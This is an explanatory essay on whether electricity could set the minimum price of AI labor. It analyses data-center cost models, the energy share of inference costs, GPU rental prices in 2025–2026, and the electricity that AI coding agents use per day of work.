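# Could electricity rather than chips set the minimum price of AI labor?

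## What would it mean for electricity to set the price of AI labor?

AI labor is work an AI system does that someone would otherwise pay a person to do, such as answering a complaint, translating a contract, or writing and testing software. It requires computer chips and the electricity to run them. Chips are expensive today and electricity costs little per task, but manufacturers may learn to make chips cheaply, while every chip will still need power. This contrast leads to the idea that AI labor will eventually cost about as much as the electricity it uses. If so, electricity prices would matter to anyone whose work a machine can do, and wages might come to follow those prices. The idea that electricity will set the price of AI labor combines several claims that need different evidence.

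### From a prompt to the power meter

Large language models, programs that have learned patterns from vast amounts of text, do most AI labor. Developers train a model once, at great expense, and then run it every time someone gives it a prompt. Running a trained model is called inference, and it is what buyers of AI labor pay for. Nikita Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), puts the training of a leading model at around 10²⁶ calculations and a chatbot's reply at roughly 10¹⁴. On those figures, a model has to answer about a trillion prompts before inference has taken as many calculations as the final training run. ChatGPT alone has roughly a billion weekly users, who would reach that total with a thousand prompts each. The capacity to do these calculations is called compute, which the industry measures in operations or hours of chip time.

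Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Providers can also bill by the token, so customers pay for both the text they send and the text they get back (Tech Newsday, *AI could be sold like electricity on a usage meter*, 2026).

People often confuse the units of electrical power and energy. The watt measures power, the rate at which a device draws electricity. A kilowatt is a thousand watts, a megawatt a million and a gigawatt a billion. The kilowatt-hour measures energy, which is power multiplied by time. *Measuring electricity*, from the U.S. government's energy statistics agency, the EIA, gives the example of a 40-watt bulb that uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours in five hours. An average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day. Builders describe data centers in megawatts or gigawatts because they need a grid connection big enough for the site's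 highest draw, but the electricity bill is based mostly on kilowatt-hours. Electricity can be cheap per kilowatt-hour even when a gigawatt connection is unobtainable, and much of the argument about AI and electricity depends on this difference.

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports unusually good measurements of the electricity used by the machines behind Google's Gemini assistant in May 2025. A prompt arrives at the data center over the internet, and software passes it to an AI computer. This computer has a host, with ordinary processors and memory, connected to trays of accelerators, the specialized chips that do the model's arithmetic. (Most accelerators in the industry are graphics processing units, or GPUs; Google also makes its own.) The accelerators first process the whole prompt (prefill), then generate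 the reply token by token (decoding), storing interim results to avoid recomputing them. Each accelerator handles prompts from many users in one batch, because a chip working on a single prompt would waste much of its capacity. Electricity also goes to cooling, power conversion, and idle machines kept on in case traffic surges or other machines break down.

All this came to 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt. The accelerators used 0.14 of that, the host processors and memory 0.06, and the idle machines and the building's overhead about 0.02 each. Engineers express the overhead as power usage effectiveness, or PUE, which is the data center's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. Google's average is 1.09, so cooling and other overhead add 9%. The total depends heavily on what is counted. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only the accelerators, and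 only in the most efficient tenth of data centers, they got 0.10 watt-hours. Ostrovsky estimates 0.6 watt-hours for a reply from a free chatbot, partly because that figure includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, a typical industrial price in the American states where data centers cluster, a dollar buys enough electricity for about 50,000 median Gemini prompts. These prompts are short exchanges, far smaller than a day's work. Agents use substantially more electricity because they read long files, reason at length and act over many steps. But even a job that used a thousand times as much electricity as a median prompt would need only about two cents' worth.

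### The wage above, the cost below

The price of AI labor has to fall between the highest price buyers will pay and the lowest price at which suppliers will keep selling. A firm that pays a clerk $200 a day, all costs included, will not pay more than $200 for a machine to do the same work, and it will pay less if somebody has to check the output. The lower limit, called the price floor, depends on suppliers' costs. A supplier without rivals can charge close to the clerk's wage, but competition among suppliers with similar models pushes the price down toward the floor. AI labor can therefore be far cheaper than a person and still sell for many times the cost of its electricity.

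Prices also move for reasons unrelated to the price floor, so they are an unreliable guide to costs. According to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), the average price of AI models, weighted by tokens sold, fell 39% in one month while GPU rents rose. EconoTimes attributes the fall to sharper competition, but some of it may reflect customers switching to cheaper models, which also lowers a weighted average.

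The floor itself depends on how far ahead one looks. In the long run a supplier has to recover its full cost: chips, buildings, electricity, staff and a return on the capital tied up. The research group Epoch AI has modeled this for a typical American data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment, and gets about $8.5 billion a year. Most of that is the purchase price of equipment spread over its life. Each dollar spent on servers counts as 24 cents a year and each dollar spent on the building as 13 cents, since buildings last longer. The electricity bill follows from the model's own inputs, which are a PUE of 1.14, average use at 71% of capacity and the price of 8.34 cents:

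1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $0.59 billion a year

Electricity is about 7% of the full cost. The assumed life of the computing equipment matters much more. The annual cost rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven, a difference of ten times the electricity bill.

In the short run, electricity already sets a floor in a limited sense, because the chips are paid for. Epoch AI has also estimated that a large data center takes about $44 billion of capital per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Switching the machines off would recover none of this capital and would save only the avoidable cost, which is mostly electricity. If the price of AI labor collapsed, the owner of the modeled data center would lose a great deal of money, but would still do better to keep running as long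 as revenue stayed above roughly $0.6 billion a year. Prices that low would not last, because nobody would order new data centers. As the existing chips wore out, supply would shrink until the price rose back toward full cost.

Even the short-run floor applies only when there are more chips than paying work for them. The H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, draws at most 0.7 kilowatts. Doubling that, a generous allowance for the host and cooling, gives about 12 cents of electricity an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that the same chip rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions in mid-October 2026. An owner who could rent out the chip at that rate has no reason to sell its output for 12 cents an hour. The $2.74 is the owner's opportunity cost, the value of the chip's best alternative use, and it is the effective floor for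 an individual seller.

There was little sign of a glut of new chips in late 2026. Ekrem Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* finds that the median advertised rent for the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, although the mix of chips on offer changed. When demand outruns supply in this way, the price can rise above even the full cost. The excess, called scarcity rent, lasts until supply catches up.

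### Altman's claim

The best-known statement of the idea comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog post, that "the cost of intelligence should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity." People who repeat the line tend to drop his condition that this happens "as datacenter production gets automated." He imagines robots that mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, chip plants and data centers. Hardware would then become cheap because making it takes hardly any human labor, leaving electricity as the main cost.

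The claim is about cost, so the price could still include a wide margin. It also has no date and no figure for what counts as "near". Automation may not bring the cost of a chip down to almost nothing, either. Robots need electricity too, so part of the chip's cost would become the cost of the energy used to make it. Raw materials and land would still have a price. Investors would still want a return for the years their money is tied up in a data center, even if robots built it.

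Altman had made the same prediction to American senators a month before the post, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143*. He said chips and network gear would keep getting cheaper, "but an electron is an electron." He also said, as the blog post does not, that the abundance of AI "will be limited by the abundance of energy." That claim is about quantity, and could be true even if the prediction about cost were false. He was answering a question about federal policy and went on to recommend investment in energy, which would benefit OpenAI as a large user of computing power. That interest is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere, though it does not make him wrong.

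He made a different point when he later compared AI with a public utility. In March 2026, according to Gizmodo, he told an infrastructure conference that people would buy intelligence "from us on a meter", as they buy electricity or water. That meter would count tokens, and a company can add any margin it likes to the cost of a token if its customers have no other supplier.

### Three claims in one

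The idea of an electricity floor combines three claims. The share claim is that electricity makes up most of the cost of producing AI labor. The scarcity claim is that electricity is the input in short supply, so the supply of power limits how much AI labor there can be. The remainder claim is Altman's prediction that electricity will be the cost that remains once hardware has become cheap. One can settle the share claim for any given year with a set of accounts. Testing the scarcity claim means finding out whether chips and buildings sit unused for lack of power, or power goes unused for lack of chips. The remainder claim depends on whether the price of hardware falls faster than the amount of electricity each task needs.

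To see how the three differ, suppose that an hour of AI labor in a made-up town costs 90 cents in chips and buildings and 10 cents in electricity, and that competition keeps the price at full cost whenever suppliers can expand.

| Situation | Chips and buildings | Electricity | Full cost | Price | Price if electricity costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of power | $0.90 | $0.10 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.10 |
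| Grid connection full | $0.90 | $0.10 | $1.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Hardware becomes cheap, plenty of power | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.15 | $0.15 | $0.25 |
| Hardware and electricity use fall together, plenty of power | $0.09 | $0.01 | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.11 |

With plenty of power, none of the three claims is true of the town. If the grid connection can serve only a thousand machines and buyers want two thousand, the price rises until half of the demand has dropped out, say at $3. Electricity is still a tenth of the cost, so the share claim is false, but the scarcity claim is true. The extra $2 is scarcity rent, which goes to whoever holds the grid connection. Doubling the price of a kilowatt-hour would reduce the rent by ten cents and leave the price of AI labor unchanged.

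Real data centers in 2026 are somewhat like this. Ostrovsky calls energy costs small next to hardware costs, but also reports that a lack of grid connections has held AI companies back and driven them to build gas-fired plants on their own sites. At the Senate hearing, Michael Intrator, who runs the computing company CoreWeave, distinguished between getting power and getting it at the scale his customers need. He expected the second to become harder as the existing system's spare capacity ran out.

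In the third row, the town has enlarged its connection and robots make the chips. The remainder claim and the share claim are both true, since electricity is now two thirds of the cost, but power is no longer scarce. Altman's post does not consider the case in the last row. Hardware becomes ten times cheaper there too, but the new chips also need a tenth of the electricity, so electricity's share of the cost does not change.

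These differences matter to people who compete with AI for work. In the row where electricity dominates the cost, an hour of AI labor sells for 15 cents, a price that few human wages could match. People could compete most easily in the row with the full grid connection, where an hour of AI labor sells for $3 and power is a tenth of the cost.

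## How much of the cost of running AI is electricity?

Epoch AI estimates that electricity makes up about 7% of the full cost, based on a model of a hypothetical one-gigawatt site. Less efficient cooling, busier machines, on-site turbines or extra grid charges, considered separately, would each leave the share below 10%. The total depends more on how long the chips last and the cost of borrowing to buy them.

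### Inside the 7%

The modeled data center uses 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, about as much as 670,000 American households. Epoch AI based its price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour on industrial electricity prices in 2024, giving more weight to states with more data center projects. The 71% utilization is an average of four estimates. The least typical input is the PUE of 1.14, which Epoch AI elsewhere compares with an American average of 1.43 for data centers of all kinds. A PUE of 1.43 would raise the electricity bill from $0.59 billion to $0.74 billion and the energy share to 8.6%. With the PUE at 1.14, running every machine at full power all year would raise the share to 9.5%.

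Maintenance, staff, land, taxes and water account for some of the other 93%, but most of it is the cost of equipment and buildings. The owner pays for these at the start. To compare them with a yearly electricity bill, Epoch AI converts them into a yearly cost with a capital recovery factor:

factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here n is the number of years the equipment lasts and r is the yearly return its investors and lenders require. At a 7% return, a $100,000 server that lasts five years has to bring in $24,400 a year. Of this, $20,000 covers the price of the server and $4,400 covers the return. Epoch AI's factor for servers and networks is almost the same, 0.24. If the server lasts three years, it has to bring in $38,100 a year, and if it lasts seven, it has to bring in $18,600.

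This is why the full cost of the modeled data center ranges from $13 billion a year if equipment lasts three years to $7 billion if it lasts seven. The electricity bill stays the same, so the energy share ranges from 4.5% to 8.4%. The share also depends on the type of server. In an earlier version of the model, a 100-megawatt site full of H100 systems cost $10.8 million per megawatt instead of $8.5 million. With the same electricity bill per megawatt, its energy share would be 5.5%.

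Nobody knows yet how long current chips will last, because a chip is retired when it is no longer worth running, which can happen long before it breaks. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), an account of the rental market by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that in 2025 financial analysts criticized any company that spread the cost of its GPUs over six years. A few months later, customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, some of them through 2028. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, by Ornn, a firm that publishes GPU price indexes, gives one reason old chips may stay useful. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on rented hardware, and the cheapest suitable one completes a task at about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. Demand for such models creates work for older chips. If that demand lasts,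 the cost of the chips will be spread over more years, and the energy share will be nearer 8% than 5%.

Borrowing costs also differ widely between owners. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave pays 7% on most of its debt, while buyers of its ordinary bonds now demand 15% or 16%. Raising the rate from 7% to 15% increases the yearly cost of five-year equipment from 24% to 30% of its purchase price. On $30 billion of equipment, that adds $1.6 billion a year, nearly three times the electricity bill.

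### The energy share as a formula

Dividing every cost by the number of kilowatt-hours the site uses gives a simple formula:

energy share = p ÷ (p + k)

The price of a kilowatt-hour is p, and k is what the supplier has to recover for chips, buildings and all other costs per kilowatt-hour used. In Epoch AI's model, p is 8 cents and k is about $1.12, which is $7.9 billion of other costs divided by 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours. The table keeps k at $1.12 and changes only p.

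| Price per kilowatt-hour | Energy share | Change in full cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cents | 3% | −4% |
| 8.34 cents | 7% | none |
| 16.7 cents | 13% | +7% |
| 30 cents | 21% | +18% |
| $1.12 | 50% | +86% |

Electricity would have to cost about 13 times as much as it does now to make up half of the full cost of running AI. A 10% rise in the price of electricity adds only 0.7% to that cost.

Electricity could also come to dominate without becoming more expensive, if other costs fell far enough. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity makes up half the total once k, the sum of all other costs per kilowatt-hour used, has also fallen to 8.34 cents, a cut of 93%. Cheaper chips lower k, but chips that do the same work with less electricity raise it, because the owner spreads the same capital cost over fewer kilowatt-hours. Progress in chip-making can therefore raise or lower electricity's share.

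### Why some estimates are higher

In October 2025 Business Insider published figures for a one-gigawatt AI data center that costs $35 billion to build and uses $1.3 billion of electricity a year. If the construction cost is spread over five years, it comes to $7 billion a year, and electricity is 16% of the combined annual cost. If it is spread over three years, electricity is 10%.

The 16% estimate is higher than Epoch AI's 7% mostly because its electricity bill is more than twice as large for a site of the same nominal size. A constant draw of one gigawatt is 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, so the $1.3 billion bill implies a price of about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if cooling uses additional power beyond the gigawatt, the implied price is 13 cents, well above what industrial customers pay in the states where data centers cluster. Using Epoch AI's bill instead lowers the share from 16%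 to 8%. The 16% estimate also divides the building cost by the number of years, which leaves out the return to investors. Adding a 7% return while keeping the higher electricity bill would lower the share from 16% to 13%.

The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2026), used a still higher share in *AI Electricity use* to estimate how much electricity OpenAI needs to serve its customers. He took the cost of answering queries from the company's 2025 accounts, about $8 billion, and assumed, without giving a breakdown, that a quarter of it was electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That gives 20 terawatt-hours. For electricity at that price to be a quarter of the total, all other costs would have to come to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, about a quarter of what they are in Epoch AI's model. OpenAI also rents much of its computing, so its costs include the owners' profits, which makes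 the electricity share of its spending smaller still. An 8% share would give 6.4 terawatt-hours instead of 20. He says he had earlier reached the same 20 from reported costs per token, but the post does not show that calculation.

One of his readers thought that even a quarter was far too low, guessed that the share was well over half, and asked what else a company could be paying for to answer queries. John Q replied that the other big cost was Nvidia's chips, "which don't last that long", followed by the data center itself. A data center's owner has to count the price of this equipment as a cost of answering queries. The reader's guess is still a natural one for anyone who has heard a laptop fan speed up while running a language model, because a laptop's owner bought the machine for other reasons and doesn't count its price as a cost of the model's answers.

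A model from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, supports the lower estimates. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) calculates what a 100-megawatt American data center would be worth to an investor over its life and how that value changes with costs. Doubling the price of electricity cuts $441 million, or a little over 4%, from a value of roughly $10 billion. Epoch AI's figures imply an electricity bill of $59 million a year for a site of this size, or about $445 million over twelve years when discounted at 8%. The match is partly luck, since the Carnegie model also includes taxes, but the two models put the electricity bill in the same range.

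### Turbines and grid charges

Epoch AI assumes that all the electricity comes from the grid, but many developers now build gas turbines on their sites, which makes power more expensive. The Carnegie model includes a version in which a data center runs on its own turbines until it is connected to the grid. Doubling the price of the turbines lowers the value of the 100-megawatt site by $168 million, so the turbines must cost about that much. A gigawatt of turbines would then cost around $0.2 billion a year, or 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, if the cost is spread over the same period as the building's. If the rest of the electricity bill stays the same, energy's share of the cost rises from 7% to about 9%.

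In the same model, doubling the price of natural gas adds only $20 million to costs, presumably because the turbines run just until the site switches to grid power. A site that burned gas for its whole life would be more exposed to fuel prices.

The industrial prices behind the 8.34 cents already include ordinary grid delivery charges, and Epoch AI counts the site's substations among the capital costs. If a utility added another 2 cents per kilowatt-hour to pay for new power lines, the energy share would rise to 8.5% and the full cost would rise by less than 2%. Some grid charges depend on the size of the connection rather than on how much electricity the customer uses. An owner who switches the machines off still pays these charges, so they are part of the full cost but not of the avoidable cost.

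### How a glut would lower prices

Owners rent out chips by the hour, so it helps to express costs per chip-hour. SemiAnalysis equates 100 megawatts with about 48,000 GB300 chips, from Blackwell, the Nvidia GPU generation after the H100, which works out to about 480,000 chips per gigawatt. Spreading the yearly costs in Epoch AI's model across those chips gives a full cost of about $2.02 per chip-hour, including 14 cents for electricity. These figures are approximate because the model assumes the slightly older GB200. They also assume that every hour is paid for. If chips sit idle a quarter of the time, each rented hour has to bring in about $2.70 to cover the full cost.

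Suppose suppliers have bought more chips than customers want at $2.02. Owners are better off renting out a chip for anything above the 14 cents of electricity it uses than leaving it idle, so they undercut one another until customers want all the chips or some owners switch theirs off. This is the strongest case for an electricity floor at today's hardware prices, because it only requires suppliers to overestimate demand and doesn't depend on robots or cheap chips.

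Even then, the price might stop well above the cost of a new chip's electricity. Old chips use more electricity for the same work, so their owners would switch them off first. Suppose a job takes 40 cents of electricity on an old chip and 10 cents on a new one. In a moderate glut of chips, the price of the job falls to 40 cents, and just enough old chips shut down to balance supply and demand. Owners of new chips still earn 30 cents per job above their electricity costs. The price falls to 10 cents only if there are too many new chips even after every old one is off. Lower prices also attract more customers, which slows the fall.

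Rental terms slow price changes further. According to SemiAnalysis, AI developers rent their largest clusters for four or five years at a time, and companies that rent out chips on demand usually keep their price fixed until too many machines are unrented or all of them are taken. A surplus of chips therefore leaves machines unrented before it lowers prices.

On the other hand, long contracts can make a fall in prices steeper. A customer who has signed up for years of rent owes the money whether or not the machines are busy, so subletting them at a loss is better than leaving them idle. If the contract includes electricity at a fixed price, the customer could even accept less than the electricity costs. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say that some AI startups have begun looking for others to rent their machines.

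### Chip rents in 2025 and 2026

The GPU rental market came closest to a glut in 2025. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) reports that more than 300 providers had entered the market and that one index of H100 rents fell from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. SemiAnalysis, in its survey of buyers and sellers, found a low of $1.70 for one-year contracts that October. Many in the industry expected rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived.

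The October low in H100 rents was still about twelve times the cost of electricity. Epoch AI estimates that the rest of the server, the network and the cooling bring peak power use to 2.44 times the chip's own, though its figures are for newer systems. On that basis, an H100 accounts for 1.7 kilowatts, or 14 cents of electricity an hour. The low was much closer to the full cost. At $10.8 million per megawatt, the figure in Epoch AI's earlier H100 model, an H100 and its share of the equipment cost around $1.50 an hour. Competition in 2025 thus seems to have removed most of the profit from renting out H100s, while rents stayed far above the cost of electricity.

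Then demand overtook supply. In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, the founder of the index company Silicon Data says rents for both old and new chips rose 15–20% in the first part of 2026, after a year when people thought they would "keep going down forever". By March, the one-year H100 contract cost $2.35, and SemiAnalysis found that half the providers it asked for even 64 H100s or H200s had none left. (The H200 is an H100 with more memory.) Rents for newer chips rose much faster. Ornn's index for the B200, a Blackwell chip, records what customers actually pay. Its readings for spring 2026 are quoted by the investor Tomasz Tunguz, and those for the autumn and winter come from two news reports, *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) and *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026). The last two columns of the table compare the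 rents with the costs given above, 14 cents and $2.02.

| 2026 | B200 rent per hour | Multiple of electricity cost | Multiple of full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | $2.31 | 17 | 1.1 |
| Late April | $4.95 | 35 | 2.5 |
| Early September | $6.38 | 46 | 3.2 |
| November 8 (peak) | about $9.95 | 71 | 4.9 |
| Late November | $9.07 | 65 | 4.5 |
| Early December | $8.92 | 64 | 4.4 |

In March, the rent was close to the full cost, as expected in a competitive market with enough supply. By November, it was almost five times as high. Some of the rise reflects more expensive hardware, since memory prices rose steeply in early 2026 and server makers raised their prices by even more. But most of it looks like a premium that owners can charge because chips are scarce. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) estimates that a B200 earns back its cost in about nine months, though the chip should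 last several years.

Other measures give lower rents. SemiAnalysis put the B200 at $6.62 an hour in early December, and most customers pay contract rates agreed earlier. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of index. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated in June that a 100-megawatt Blackwell site takes in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Epoch AI estimates that a site of that size costs $71 million a month, including $5 million for electricity. Revenue would have to fall by almost two thirds to equal the full cost, and by more than 97% to equal the cost of electricity alone.

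Signs of a surplus appeared in late November 2026. SpaceX, which rents out AI chips on a large scale, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to a SemiAnalysis report described by SpaceX资讯. The AI company Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the going rate. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, called SpaceX the "first canary" of the rental market and pointed out that new American limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips would free up more capacity.

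The evidence for a real glut is thin so far. SpaceX had been charging small customers more than large ones, and its price cut roughly removed the difference. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, replied that only deployments of up to about 5,000 GPUs were getting cheaper and that its average rent was rising. Musk has an interest in saying so because SpaceX rents out GPUs, but the index companies have less at stake, and Сизов reports that they also saw no drop in demand. In the same report, the head of one cloud company estimated that the limits on Chinese customers would return perhaps a gigawatt of capacity to the market, which he thought too little to cause an extreme glut. An H200 draws as much power as an H100, so at $5 an hour it still rents for about 35 times the cost of its electricity.

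A surplus of chips could also fail to lower rents. 中财网 reports a worry that chips will be delivered faster than data centers can install them. Owners can't rent out chips that aren't installed, so rents for installed chips could stay high despite the surplus.

Token prices fell during 2026 while chip rents rose. The fall doesn't show that prices were approaching a floor set by electricity, because a company that rents its chips has to cover the rent before it makes any profit. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the savings may come from models that need less chip time per token. To the extent that the price cuts come from the price war, sellers are giving up margin or selling at a loss, and prices could rise again when the war ends.

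Electricity does seem to set the minimum rent at the bottom of the market, among chips that most AI companies have stopped using. In Sarı's index of advertised prices, rents for the oldest group of GPUs fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026, while rents for the newest more than doubled. The cheapest offers are far lower. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* listed a V100, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, at about 5 cents an hour. A V100 draws up to 0.3 kilowatts, so with its share of the server and cooling it uses about 5 or 6 cents' worth of electricity an hour at full power. One lowest offer is weak evidence of a market price, and the same page listed an H100 at 16 cents when most customers were paying dollars. But 5 cents is about what one would expect for a nine-year-old chip whose owner recovered its purchase price long ago and has few other uses for it.

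## How much electricity does a day of AI work use?

A workday-equivalent is the amount of AI output that would take a person eight hours to produce. Producing it probably takes about 3 kilowatt-hours of electricity, a tenth of what an average American household uses in a day. Reasonable assumptions give estimates from 0.6 to 20 kilowatt-hours. The range is wide because the leading AI companies don't publish how much electricity their agents use, so outsiders have to count tokens and estimate the energy each one uses, or work backward from what tokens cost.

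### Why energy per prompt is a poor guide to agents

The 2025 figures from Google (0.24 watt-hours for the median Gemini prompt) and Altman (0.34 watt-hours for the average ChatGPT query) describe short chat exchanges. The software developer Simon Couch complains in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026) that the figures come with very little detail about, for example, how many tokens a typical prompt contains. Google also calculated its median in an unusual way, ranking its models by average energy per prompt and reporting the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. A minority of demanding requests to other models could use most of the electricity without changing Google's figure.

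Unlike a chatbot, an agent can turn one short message into five or ten long queries. When a user types a message into Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the program sends it to the model along with standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. On Couch's computer, the instructions and descriptions alone came to almost 20,000 tokens. The model responds with a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The computer runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which then makes another tool call. *CacheWise* (2026), a study of Claude Code sessions on real software projects, found orders of magnitude more turns in those sessions than in earlier collections of AI traffic.

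Because the model goes over the whole conversation at every step, the number of tokens grows faster than the number of steps. If each step adds m tokens to the conversation, then over n steps the model processes

m + 2m + 3m + … + nm = m × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, a 20-step job takes 210,000 tokens and a 155-step job takes about 12 million. Eight separate 20-step jobs would take about 1.7 million in total. A day of work split into short, independent tasks can therefore need far fewer tokens than one long task, although agents limit the growth in token use by summarizing older parts of the conversation.

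### Cached tokens

Most of the tokens an agent goes through need little new computation, because the provider has processed them before. Providers cache the interim results from earlier requests and reuse them as long as the beginning of the conversation stays the same. According to *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), this can cut the price of input by up to 90% and the delay by up to 85%. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that the cache supplied a large share of the repeated text, but not all of it. Stored context takes up memory, and a provider that deletes it during a long pause has to process the text again when the conversation resumes.

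Rereading cached text still uses energy. In November 2026 Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, derived a formula for the energy of a single request from the calculations and memory reads that a model has to perform. They fitted its four constants to measurements of 13 open models on H100 chips, with an average error of 12%. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the formula gives the GPU's energy in joules (a watt-hour is 3,600 joules):

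energy ≈ 0.0178 × N + 0.0000341 × W × (C + W ÷ 2) + 0.0246 × W

N is the number of new input tokens, C is the number of tokens in the whole input, including the cached part, and W is the number of tokens the model writes. The N term is the energy used to process new text. The term with C is the energy used to read the cache, since the model reads the entire context for every token it writes. The last term is the rest of the energy used to write tokens, which doesn't depend on the context.

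Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues applied the formula to a typical request from GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding agent. The request has 68,000 input tokens, 63,000 of them cached, and 247 output tokens.

| Request | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|
| 5,000 new tokens, no earlier context | 138 |
| 68,000 tokens, nothing cached | 1,788 |
| 68,000 tokens, 63,000 cached | 669 |

Caching removes almost all the energy needed to process the old text, but the request still uses 4.8 times as much energy as one with a short context. Reading the cache accounts for 86% of the remaining energy, so the energy used per cached token rises with the amount the model writes. The formula ignores batching and covers only models that fit on one chip and use all their parameters for every token. Its ratios are therefore more useful here than its absolute values in joules.

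Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how energy use divides between kinds of token in *Long Live the Librarian!*. They had agents repair bugs in open-source software, recorded the GPU's energy use during each model call, and used regression to estimate the energy per token of each kind. On a B200 running the open model Qwen3.6-27B, a cached token took 2 millijoules, a new input token 34 and a written token 3,512. The figure for written tokens presumably includes the energy used to read the cache, because the model reads the cache as it writes each token.

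Energy estimates for commercial models often rely on price lists, which match these measurements reasonably well for cached input but poorly for output. Anthropic charges a tenth as much for cached input as for new input, and the measured energy ratio was about 6%. It charges five times as much for output as for new input, but output used about 100 times as much energy. The total number of tokens can be just as misleading. A team of agents called HyperAgent used 41% fewer tokens per repair than a single agent running the same model, but more than twice the energy, because it produced more output.

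### Batching and idle time

The energy needed to generate a token also depends on how many conversations share the GPU. For each token, the GPU must fetch the model's parameters from memory, but one fetch can serve many conversations. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured the effect on a server with two Blackwell GPUs running Qwen3.8-27B. As chat requests rose from one to 16 per second, the GPUs drew only a fifth more power but the server generated 3.7 times as many tokens, so the electricity per token fell by more than two thirds, to 0.92 joules.

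They then had one agent at a time work through 50 software repairs on the same server. This used 58 joules per written token, 63 times as much as when the server was busiest. Whenever the agent ran a command or a software test, the GPUs were nearly idle and their power fell from about 800 watts to 150, while the CPUs and fans kept running. The whole server averaged 1,406 watts.

Most of the 63-fold difference comes from the lack of batching. When Luo and colleagues gave the server mathematics problems one at a time, with short prompts and no tools, it used 30 joules per token, 32 times as much as at its busiest. The agent's long contexts and its waits for tools only doubled that. A commercial provider can avoid much of this extra energy use by filling the gaps in one agent's work with requests from others, but not all of it, because long conversations take up more memory and fewer fit in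 each batch.

Longer reasoning can also increase the electricity a model uses for the same job. With extended thinking switched on, the model wrote 75% more tokens on a set of competition mathematics problems and used 76% more energy, so the energy per token hardly changed.

Luo and colleagues reported 0.83 kilowatt-hours for each software repair. Cho and colleagues reported 0.016, about a fiftieth as much, for a single agent repairing bugs from the same collection with a model of the same size. Luo and colleagues counted the whole server's electricity use from start to finish, including pauses, while Cho and colleagues counted only the GPU's use above idle during model calls. The agent in Luo and colleagues' study also wrote about three times as many tokens. If a programmer needed an hour for each repair, which is a guess, an eight-hour day's worth of repairs would take 0.13 kilowatt-hours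 by Cho and colleagues' count and 6.6 by Luo and colleagues'.

### What the logs of heavy users show

Both experiments used models far smaller than the ones that do most paid work. For the large commercial models, the logs of people who use agents every day provide actual token counts, although the energy is still an estimate. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analyzed eight weeks of his own Claude Code logs, from May 31 to July 25, 2026, for The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. Claude Code records the number of tokens in every model call, but it repeats each record several times and the files also existed in two copies, so he removed the duplicates before adding up the tokens.

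Hausfather had typed 1,138 prompts, which led to just over 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of the tokens were cached text the model reread, and only 0.4% were text it wrote. He converted the tokens into electricity with three published sets of energy factors, one of them Couch's, and assumed that a cached token uses between 1% and 25% as much energy as a new one. His central estimate is 170 kilowatt-hours, with a range of 70 to 330. If each prompt had used only as much electricity as a chat prompt, the total would have been 0.3 kilowatt-hours.

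He used an average of 3.0 kilowatt-hours a day. On his heaviest day, when several agents worked in parallel on a large geographical analysis, he used about 11. The true figure could lie outside his range because the three sets of factors may share a mistake. Two of them rely on Anthropic's price list, and the company publishes no energy figures to check them against.

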